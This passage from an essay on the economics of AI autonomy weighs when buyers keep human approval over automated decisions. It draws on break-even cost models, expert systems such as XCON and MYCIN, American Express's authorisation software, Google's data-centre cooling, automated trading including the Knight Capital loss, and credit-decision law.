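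Errors can also compound, as when an agent builds on its own unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a model much like the one above. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of a review and *h* the harm expected from one unreviewed action, the cost per action is *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*), where *β* measures how strongly errors spread. With *β* at zero, the buyer should review everything if *h* is larger than *r* and nothing if it is smaller. With *β* at 1.5 and *h* at about 30 percent of *r*, the cheapest arrangement leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed, because reviewing the rest limits how far errors spread.

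Being able to undo mistakes lowers the average loss from each one. Suppose a mistake costs $1,000 if it isn't corrected, well above the $143 at which approval breaks even. If nine in ten mistakes are noticed and cost $20 each to undo, the average loss falls to $118, and the buyer gains by letting the system act and correcting it afterwards. This depends on someone noticing the mistakes. Customers will complain if a shop refuses them a refund, but they may not report being refunded twice.

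All this assumes that the buyer bears the whole loss. If a mistake costs $1,000 but only $100 of that falls on the buyer, then at a 2 percent error rate the buyer gains 60 cents per decision by dropping approval, while everybody else loses $12.60. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to become common because the cost of automating work is falling fast, while checking that work takes human time, which limits how cheap it can get. Firms then find it profitable to deploy agents that nobody has verified and leave others to bear the risk. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure how large the problem is. Catalini, Hui and Wu also warn against using AI to check AI, since the two may share blind spots. At the same error rate, an automated reviewer that costs two cents and catches 70 percent of mistakes would pay for itself whenever a mistake costs more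 than $1.43, but it has no value if it misses the same mistakes as the system it checks.

The same conflict can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models employees who decide whether to use AI and how carefully to check its work. They do the checking, but their employer bears much of the loss from mistakes. In the model, a small difference in how well an employee can spot errors can be enough to switch that employee from checking the AI's work to passing it on unread, even if everyone is rational and knows how reliable the AI is. An employer that requires human approval may therefore get sign-offs from employees who haven't read the work.

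### The human as the slowest step

Gwern's economic case for agents begins with Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes of machine time and 30 minutes of human time. Making the machine ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 33, or only 1.8 times faster. Removing the human as well cuts it to three minutes, or 20 times faster. With the original machine, removing the human would only have doubled the speed. The faster the machine gets, the more the buyer gains by removing the human, and Gwern argues that this can justify using an agent that is worse than the human in other respects.

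GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, indicates how large the effect is. Lijo compares OpenAI's statement that frontier models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts with the GDPval paper's figures for GPT-5. Once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures, the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Even if every output were perfect, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. Better models than GPT-5 can approach that limit, but a buyer can exceed it only by speeding up the review or skipping some of it.

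Gwern adds that people may eventually introduce more errors than they correct. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Speed is valuable only when delay does harm, so Gwern's argument for agents is strongest where a rival can act first, as in high-frequency trading. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which a person and a machine have no time to communicate before each action, so the person can only hand over the choice or keep it. By contrast, spending half an hour checking a translated contract that nobody needs until Friday costs little more than the checker's wages. Gwern expects buyers to prefer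 agents unless they are "considerably worse", which seems right for frequent, low-stakes decisions. For a rare decision with a great deal at stake, an agent that is only slightly worse can be a bad choice however fast it is.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Economists studied similar choices between bosses and employees long before anyone sold AI agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each choose how much effort to put into investigating possible projects. If the boss has learned enough, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because overruling him blindly might lead to something worse. The subordinate then has real but not formal authority,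 and this happens more often when the boss has too much to oversee or must decide quickly.

A manager who approves an agent's actions without understanding them is in the same position. The firm pays for the review but gets almost no protection from it, so it loses little by abolishing it. Aghion and Tirole also find that bosses should delegate decisions that matter little to them, which fits the break-even model. They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can stop the project later. Stopping it causes some loss, so she does so only when letting it continue would cause a greater one. A buyer who lets an agent act and reverses its worst mistakes does much the same.

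One of the main reasons for delegating to employees does not apply to software. Employees show more initiative when the boss cannot overrule them, but a program needs no such encouragement. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the human working alongside the program still needs encouragement. If the AI often finds the answer, the employee has less reason to look for it and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

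Suppose, in their model, that the firm's best option is worth 100 and the employee's favourite is worth 80 to the firm, though he is equally happy with either. Without AI, he always does the research, and the firm gets 80. An AI that finds the best option 40 percent of the time reduces his effort by 40 percent. The firm then gets 64 if he keeps the final say and 69 if the AI has it, both less than it gets without AI. If the AI finds the best option 90 percent of the time, the firm gets 89 if the employee has the final say and 91 if the AI does. In this example, using the AI only for advice is never best for the firm, which should use no AI until the success rate passes 75 percent and then give it the final say.

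The example assumes that people's effort falls steeply as AI improves. Athey and colleagues find that if effort hardly responds, a firm may do best to leave decisions with people and give them better AI, the arrangement the market claim predicts. In the 2024 fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probabilities reduced their effort by about a tenth and only slightly affected the quality of what they found out for themselves. This is some evidence that effort falls only a little, at least among people paid for each correct answer.

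### The determinants of autonomy

No single factor in the model determines how much authority a buyer should grant. If a human review costs $2 and catches 70 percent of mistakes, reviewing a system that is wrong one time in five is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than about $14, so the system should act alone if a mistake costs $5. For a system that is wrong once in 100,000 decisions, the threshold is about $286,000, so it should still ask for approval if a mistake costs $1 million. The table lists the six factors and what can change them.

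| Determinant | Dropping approval pays when | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system rarely errs, and enough checks have shown it | Better models; longer records of use |
| Stake | A mistake costs less than the break-even stake | Spending limits; splitting large actions into small ones |
| Cost of checking | A review is expensive for the number of mistakes it catches | Tests, citations and clearer interfaces, which favour keeping approval |
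| Speed | Waiting for a person costs money or lets a rival act first | Faster machines; deadlines; competition |
| Reversibility | Somebody will notice a mistake and can undo it cheaply | Backups; cancellation periods; monitoring |
| Who pays for mistakes | Most of the loss falls on people other than the buyer | Liability law, contracts and insurance |

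## Expert systems: why the first commercial AI mostly gave advice

Expert systems are the best evidence for premise 4 of the market claim, that commercial AI so far has consisted of tools. Companies bought many of these systems in the 1980s, and most of the systems advised a person on what to do. But American Express let one of its systems decide some cases without a person, and similar programs had been running machinery in some factories since about 1980.

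### If-then rules and how a program chains them

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules, separate from the program that applies them. Developers usually collect the rules by showing specialists the system's mistakes and asking what it should have done.

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) gives an example of a rule from R1, later called XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble computers. Roughly, the rule is that if the program is fitting circuit boards, the next board connects terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable slot is free, then the program should check the panel space. R1 kept a list of facts about the order. On each cycle it found the rules whose conditions matched those facts, applied one and updated the list, so that other rules then matched. If two rules matched and one was more specific, it applied that one. This way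 of working from facts to conclusions is called forward chaining.

MYCIN, a medical program, used backward chaining. It started with a possible conclusion, such as that a certain bacterium had caused an infection, and looked for rules that would support it. If a rule's condition depended on other rules, the program checked those too, and it asked the doctor for any information the rules could not supply. Each rule had a number showing how strongly it supported its conclusion. If two rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 supported the same bacterium, their combined strength was 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

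*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's developers were somewhat surprised that such a simple method could match experts. But most of MYCIN's rules recorded that one fact was evidence for another without recording why. A system like this is brittle, meaning it can perform well on familiar cases and fail badly on one its specialists never thought of.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. In 1979 its VAX-11/780 had about 420 possible components. Employees called technical editors checked that the parts of each order would work together and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the computer. Digital had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary software and failed.

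McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a prototype with about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. Five months later it had about 750 rules. In late 1979, six experts examined its output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. Ten of these were in details finer than the technical editors normally worked out. Checking the first order took eight hours, the second took two, and the rest took about an hour each.

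Digital then started using the program but kept a person in charge of it. The technical editor for these computers became its "supervisor" and examined each diagram before it went to the technicians. Between May and December 1980, supervisors filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders, although Digital had expected at least 90 percent to be right. The causes were split fairly evenly between wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input and mistakes by the supervisors. The first three were faults in XCON's own knowledge, and they affected roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott's explanation was that the 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

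The factory staff also objected when XCON correctly added missing parts to orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building the program. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary part, but the factory preferred to assemble what the customer had ordered and ask about the missing parts. The developers changed XCON to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without. Its users were happy to let it decide where parts went, but they wanted customers to decide what to buy.

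XCON then improved greatly. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that it had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 computer that Digital made in the United States. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts its accuracy at 95 to 98 percent over 80,000 orders by 1986. Both that account and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* say it saved $25 million a year.

Polit calls the program an integral part of manufacturing but does not mention whether anyone still approved each diagram. A thorough check took experts about an hour, and at most one order in 20 was wrong, so checking would by then have been much harder to justify. Technicians would also have found many of the mistakes when they assembled and tested the machine. If the supervisors had stopped checking, XCON was making the decisions and the technicians were carrying them out, much as Aja Huang placed stones for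 AlphaGo.

### MYCIN and the doctors who never used it

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the program's opening instructions, which describe it as "designed to advise you". MYCIN was a research project and never went on sale, so its failure to reach hospitals is weak evidence about commercial demand. However, its evaluation was unusually careful.

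*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which doctors often have to treat before they know the cause. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student each chose a treatment for every case from the same written summary. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these nine prescriptions and the treatment the patient had actually received, without knowing that a program had produced one of them.

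| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where at least five of the eight raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
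| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, so the safer conclusion is that it was about as good as the specialists, not better. The patients' own doctors matched it on the last two measures partly by prescribing more drugs. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three when one or none would have been enough.

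The raters also disagreed a lot with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while four others wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. A hospital considering letting MYCIN prescribe without approval would have struggled to work out MYCIN's error rate, which the break-even calculation requires.

Even as an adviser, MYCIN faced mundane obstacles. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. This could take half an hour or even an hour. The developers considered linking the machines but lacked the resources, and the research computer that ran MYCIN was too unreliable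 for hospital work. Funding was hard to find, two medical experts were leaving, and the team wanted to move on to other problems. They stopped developing the program in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

Its successor, ONCOCIN, helped with chemotherapy and avoided most of these problems. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in 1981, spending five to seven minutes at the terminal instead of filling in a form by hand. Better access to data and a faster program got the system into the clinic, but it remained an adviser, proposing treatments that doctors could accept or change.

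### American Express and the charges that computers could not settle

American Express's ordinary software already approved most card purchases by itself. It referred the rest to human authorizers, for example when a customer hadn't paid earlier bills or when the size or frequency of purchases suggested fraud. The Authorizer's Assistant dealt with these referrals.

Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the system as an adviser. It retrieved the customer's record, suggested polite questions for the authorizer to ask by telephone, and recommended whether to approve the charge, with reasons based on company policy. In tests it judged 96.5 percent of transactions correctly, while human authorizers averaged 85 percent. Kingston does not explain how the testers decided which judgments were correct, and his sources included an employee of Inference,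 which supplied the software used to build the system. He also notes that it lacked common sense. It could not learn anything from the name of a shop, or make allowances for a customer who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby.

By 1992 the system had more authority. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes it resolving some referred charges automatically and passing the others to a person, with advice. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that the system did the work of 700 authorizers. People decided only the charges that neither the ordinary software nor the expert system could settle.

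Dzierzanowski and colleagues described a second system, the Credit Assistant, which reviewed accounts that might be at risk of default or fraud. It could recommend cancelling a card, but an analyst made the decision. Managers could use a control panel to give it more authority to resolve certain cases when the workload was unexpectedly high. The break-even model predicts this, because a long queue raises the cost of waiting for a person. American Express was paying for a system whose autonomy it could adjust, and it planned further versions that would decide some cases and write letters to customers on their own.

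The company's experience also shows why a count of AI products exaggerates the demand for advice. Computers were already handling routine charges on their own, but nobody called that software AI. Developers tried expert systems on the work that ordinary programs couldn't do and people still did. A program that advised those people was the natural first product, whatever buyers wanted in the long run.

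### Cement kilns that a program controlled

A cement kiln is a long, rotating steel tube that heats ground limestone and clay to about 1,450°C. Operators used to adjust the fuel, air and feed by rules of thumb, such as adding a little coal if the hottest part of the kiln was cooling. F. L. Smidth, a Danish company that builds cement plants, turned such rules into a controller and sold it from about 1980.

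The controller used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Suppose one rule raises the fuel by 4 percent if the temperature is low, and another leaves it unchanged if the temperature is normal. If the current reading counts as 25 percent low and 75 percent normal, the controller raises the fuel by 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1 percent. It then reads the sensors again and repeats the calculation. Engineers call this a closed loop because the program's actions change the readings that determine its next action, with no person in between.

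These buyers were much more like American Express than like a hospital. Their plants already had sensors the program could read and motors and valves it could adjust. The effect of a small change showed up soon enough for the next change to correct it, whereas a doctor may wait days to learn whether an antibiotic has worked. A plant could limit how far the controller moved each setting, and an operator on duty could take over. The kiln needed adjusting day and night, so approving every change would have been almost as much work for an operator as running the kiln by hand. For this task, premise 2 of the market claim, that advice delivers nearly all the value of action, was plainly false.

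An expert system could have plenty of live sensor data and still only give advice. Kingston describes ESCORT, which a British consultancy developed to help operators of industrial plants, where an alarm might sound every three or four minutes. About 80 percent of alarms were false or came from a fault somewhere else in the plant. ESCORT worked out which alarms indicated real faults and listed them in order of urgency for repair, but it had no means of making the repairs. BP was installing it at a chemical plant in Scotland.

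The table places the systems on the three scales of autonomy.

| System | Execution authority | Breadth of task | Length of unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCON in 1980 | Acts after approval | Varied choices in one domain | One order: minutes of computing and about 1,000 steps |
| MYCIN | Advises | Varied choices in one domain | None, since a doctor answers questions throughout |
| Authorizer's Assistant by 1992 | Acts alone on some charges, advises on others | One fixed decision: whether to approve a charge | Long for the charges it settles, though each decision is separate |
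| Kiln controller | Acts alone | Varied choices in one domain | Hours, with an operator on duty |

### Preference, brittleness, data and liability

Some buyers did want advice. Kingston mentions a program that advised British employers on whether they could lawfully dismiss an employee and what an unfair dismissal might cost them. It had sold over 100 copies by mid-1988. An employer rarely makes this decision, a mistake is expensive, and carrying it out takes little time once the legal question is settled, so an agent would have added almost nothing.

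In other cases it is harder to tell whose preference mattered. Digital used an expert system called SID to generate 93 percent of the logic gates in the processor of its VAX 9000 computer. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* reports that SID's results were in many cases better than the experts' own, but that the program was highly controversial and logic designers ended it once the project was complete. They may have had good technical reasons, but SID was also doing their work.

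Brittleness explains more of why expert systems mostly gave advice. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON needed a supervisor in 1980 because so many of its diagrams were wrong, and American Express kept people to handle cases that called for common sense. Both companies relied on their systems more as the systems proved reliable, which suggests that they had objected to the mistakes rather than the autonomy.

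Missing data connections mattered most in medicine. They also favour advice, because a person who has to type in the facts is already at the screen when the answer appears and can approve it with little extra effort. Once the program gets its facts directly from a database or a sensor, the buyer has to pay someone to be there to approve its answers. American Express and the cement companies had programs connected this way, but Stanford's doctors did not.

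The evidence on liability is thin. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer systems that would give medical advice. The physicians rated serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice slightly unlikely, averaging 0.32 on a scale from −2 (very likely) to +2 (very unlikely). Their most important requirement was that a system should explain its advice. They did not insist that its diagnoses always be correct, but they firmly rejected making it the standard for acceptable practice. More than half of them had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were probably more favourable than most doctors. The survey suggests that fear of lawsuits was not what kept doctors from using advisers. It is weak evidence about programs that prescribe drugs by themselves, because a doctor who takes advice still makes the decision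 and is responsible for it.

### The collapse of the market

Most companies that wanted an expert system bought software for building one. Software Memories' *AI memories* names Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group as the leading start-ups that sold it. Customers often ran this software on expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. The market for these computers collapsed from about 1987, as cheaper general-purpose machines became good enough to replace them. Over the next few years, many of the software vendors shrank, merged or closed. Some founders later discussed the crash and the industry's hubris at a meeting recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019). The American military also cut its spending on AI in these years, so customers were not responsible for all of the decline.

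The collapse is poor evidence that buyers preferred tools, because most of the products they stopped buying were tools. It doesn't show that they wanted agents either, though cement companies went on buying kiln controllers. We can learn almost nothing about liability from it, because no change in the law triggered it and many of the customers were manufacturers and financial companies, which had no professional licence at stake.

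It fits the brittleness explanation much better. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because people had to keep correcting and extending the rules. Digital constantly offered new components, and each one could require new rules. It trained its own staff for this work with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship, which few smaller companies could have afforded. Advisers and agents both need this upkeep, so its cost helps explain why the market shrank but not why most products gave advice. The risk between updates does favour advice, because a person may notice that a recommendation is out of date before anyone acts on it.

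Connections to company data helped determine which systems lasted. American Express built the Credit Assistant's rules on ordinary workstations, then ran them on the mainframes that held its customers' records. The Authorizer's Assistant also moved off its Lisp machines, and was still in use after most of the industry that had produced it was gone. A vendor quoted by BizRules, a consultant's website, said the system had run continuously for 13 years and was maintained by five people.

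## Software that decides alone: trading, lending, advertising and cooling

When American Express was buying expert systems to advise its staff on difficult charges, its ordinary software was already approving the easy ones by itself. Other firms have since bought a great deal of software that repeatedly makes and carries out one narrow kind of decision. These purchases test premise 2 of the market claim, that advice delivers nearly all the value of action, because most of the buyers could have paid a person to approve each decision.

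### Card payments, mortgages and advertisements

When a customer pays by card, the bank that issued the card has a second or two to accept or refuse the payment. In 1992 the Californian company HNC Software began selling Falcon, a program that learned from past transactions to score how closely each purchase resembled fraud. A bank can have an analyst review high-scoring purchases or block them automatically, and automatic blocking became routine. If a bank handled 10 million purchases a day and the program flagged one in 1,000, reviewing each for five minutes would mean paying for more than 800 hours of work a day, and all 10,000 customers would have to wait at the till. It is cheaper to block the purchase and let the customer confirm it by phone or text message.

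Mortgage lenders gave software less authority. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders, each introduced an underwriting program in 1995. The lender enters the applicant's income, debts, credit history and deposit, and within minutes the program reports whether the loan meets the buyer's standards. A human underwriter reviews the applications that the program does not clear. Employees still verify the documents and make the loan, and the lender may have to buy it back if the information was wrong. Although the program formally only advises, it has much of the real authority over the risk assessment, because a lender that can sell a loan based on the program's result has little reason to assess the risk again.

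Advertisers delegate more completely. Many searches and page views set off an auction for the advertising space, which ends before the page has loaded. The advertiser gives the bidding software a budget and a target, such as paying no more than $40 in advertising per sale. If the software estimates that 2 percent of people like this visitor buy after clicking, a click is worth 0.02 × $40 = 80 cents. If it estimates 5 percent, a click is worth $2. A bad estimate wastes a dollar or so, less than it would cost to have somebody check the bid. The advertiser supervises by reading reports and changing the budget or the target. The company selling the space, such as Google, often supplies the bidding software too, so the software may be popular partly because sellers encouraged its use and partly because advertisers wanted it.

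### Google's data centres, first with advice and then without

Google used both modes for the same job, cooling its data centres. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on records from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted how efficiently the site would use energy, as Evans and Gao (2016) explain in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommendations that would break operating limits. In a test at one working data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. The site's total overhead, meaning the energy it used beyond what the computers consumed, fell by 15 percent.

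At this stage operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators said they had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out its recommendations "required too much operator effort and supervision", and they wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

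DeepMind and Google then gave the system direct control at several data centres. Every five minutes, it reads the sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions, and sends the best permitted ones to the site. It discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system checks them again. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can switch back to the ordinary rules at any time. The developers also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

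Energy use per unit of cooling was 12 percent better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30 percent better nine months later. Both figures are below the 40 percent of 2016, but the comparison is rough because the earlier result came from a test at one site and the later ones are running averages over a year. These accounts don't show that the agent saved more energy than the tool. The tool may well have delivered nearly all of the energy savings, as premise 2 requires. The operators still asked for the agent because they had to do the work that the tool left over.

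Tallinn suggested that one simple loop would turn an adviser into an agent. Google made essentially that change here, but Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms that came with it. The loop may be trivial to write, but much more engineering was needed before anyone would let it run a data centre.

Google owns DeepMind, so no outside customer was paying, and both accounts come from the developers. A building outside Google is a better test of whether the method works elsewhere. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar system with the equipment company Trane at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. In one comparison, the AI and Trane's usual controller ran the cooling on alternate days, so that the weather was similar for both. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at the university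 and 13 percent less at the complex. These were experiments, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes from a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have used predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the equipment. If so, Google got a useful agent without the training method that led Karnofsky to expect agents to be easier to build than tools.

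### Trading too fast for approval

A pension fund that wants to buy 500,000 shares will push up the price if it orders them all at once. Its traders can give the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into many small orders and chooses the time, price and size of each. People still decide what to buy. High-frequency trading firms let software decide that too, and may hold a share for less than a second. They can't wait for a person to act on a recommendation, because the price will have changed by then.

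By February 2026, the EU's markets regulator considered professional trading without algorithms an exception (ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026)). Investors' own trading desks use them less, for nearly 40 percent of their share trading, according to the research firm Coalition Greenwich. *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes the president of the New York Stock Exchange as saying that the exchange received 1.2 trillion order messages on its busiest day that April, compared with about 350 billion on a volatile day four years earlier. That is about 50 million messages a second over a trading session of six and a half hours. Most orders never lead to a trade, so the number exaggerates how much business is done, but a person or a program had to decide on each one. The exchange also uses AI to look for market abuse, because people could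 not keep up.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of the trading volume in US-listed shares. One of its programs filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, traced how this program nearly destroyed the firm in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

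The fault dated back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order had been filled, and in 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the installation.

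On the morning of August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal that the orders were complete. Staff saw large holdings building up but could not tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

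Over about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion more, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014) notes that Knight needed $400 million in new cash to stay solvent. The year after the loss, Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm.

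The loss averaged only about $115 per trade, but the average stake is a poor measure of risk when one fault can repeat millions of times. Gwern finds the episode unsurprising, since no high-frequency firm can keep many humans in the loop and stay profitable, and the few it has will struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. That is fair, but Knight did have people watching and lacked an automatic stop. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, which no software enforced. Knight's main risk monitor didn't display the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already. A program that refused new orders once the account passed its limit would have prevented most of the loss without delaying ordinary trades.

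### What traders and regulators changed

Regulators and exchanges mostly responded with automatic limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that stop orders which look mistaken or would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and agreed to pay $12 million (SEC (2013)). Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago recommended caps on how many orders a firm can send in a given period, limits on its holdings and losses, and a "kill switch" to cut it off. By December 2012, exchanges in America and Europe were putting such safeguards in place, according to Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*.

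In 2014 the SEC also adopted stricter technology rules for exchanges and some other market operators. Treasury & Risk's *Upgrade to Stock Exchange Technology Rules* (2014) reports that the rules excluded brokers such as Knight, over the objections of two commissioners.

European rules now distinguish two kinds of control, which ESMA calls hard and soft blocks. A hard block stops any order beyond a fixed price, value or volume, and a trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and ESMA recommends that it require an active step, such as retyping the order, before the trader can proceed. Traders therefore still approve unusual orders, while ordinary ones go straight through. ESMA also says the algorithmic trading rules apply whenever a program chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, so firms cannot avoid them by having a trader authorise each order.

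Automated trading kept growing under these rules, which suggests that firms still found it profitable after paying for the controls. The benefit to everyone else is less clear. SEC staff concluded in the *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that algorithms had improved trading in normal conditions, but that some types may worsen periods of stress. Firms have little reason to take any such harm into account, because most of it falls on other people.

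### Explanations and appeals for borrowers

Lending law protects applicants when software makes the decision. Under the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. A lender can comply while leaving the decision to software, provided that the software can identify which factors, such as recent missed payments, counted most. The law has therefore favoured models that lenders can explain over models that are accurate but hard to explain.

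The EU went further with its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may still make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. If one loan applicant in 20 requests a review, the lender pays staff to review five applications in every 100 rather than all of them.

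Credit scoring can fall under Article 22 even if an employee approves whatever the score suggests. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving Schufa, a German credit bureau, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Like ESMA, the court considered who really makes the decision.

The EU's AI Act classifies these uses by who might be harmed. It lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts fraud detection, and ESMA notes that the high-risk list also omits algorithmic trading. None of these laws requires a person to approve every decision, so the laws have changed how firms build and supervise such software more than whether firms buy it.

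### Premise 2 for narrow tasks

| Software | What it decides | How often | Usual stake | Supervision that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud blocking | Whether to block a purchase | At every purchase | The price of the purchase, or a lost sale | Customers can confirm purchases; analysts study patterns |
| Mortgage underwriting | Whether the risk is acceptable | Once per application | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Staff verify documents, judge unclear cases and make the loan |
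| Advertising bids | What to offer for one space | At each auction | Cents to a few dollars | Budgets, targets and reports |
| Data-centre cooling | Equipment settings | Every five minutes | A little wasted energy, unless the limits fail | Two sets of automatic checks; operators can take over |
| Trading | Time, price and size of orders | Up to thousands of times a second | Small, unless a fault repeats | Automatic limits, kill switches and staff on watch |

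As the break-even model predicts, buyers kept people closest to the decision in mortgages, where each mistake is expensive and an applicant can wait a day. Premise 2 is false for bidding and high-frequency trading, since advice that arrives after the auction has closed is worth nothing. Premise 2 is nearly true for mortgages. Card fraud lies in between, because an analyst's approval would have some value but would rarely be worth the wait.

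A defender of the market claim could reply that none of this software is an agent in any interesting sense, since a bidding program is much like a thermostat and nobody worried that it would run a company. These systems do have high execution authority and very little breadth, so their success is poor evidence that buyers would hand over a whole job. Premise 2 is about approval, however, and these buyers could have kept approval but chose to drop it. The reply also removes much of the evidence for the market claim. Google Maps and Watson are narrow too, so excluding narrow agents means excluding narrow tools as well, which would leave hardly any commercial AI from before the 2020s to argue from.

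These buyers were comfortable letting software decide alone partly because its tasks were narrow. A bid, an order and a temperature setting are all numbers, so the owner can set limits in advance and have another program enforce them. Such limits are much harder to write for a system that answers letters or negotiates with suppliers, because a serious mistake may look like ordinary work.

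## Recommender systems: advice to the user, control of the feed

Recommender systems choose what people see on services such as YouTube, Instagram and Netflix, and they are harder to classify than a bidding program. Each video they show is only a suggestion, and viewers turn down most suggestions. In an interview reported by PPC Land (2026), Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, told video makers that even their own subscribers probably click about 10 percent of the time or less.

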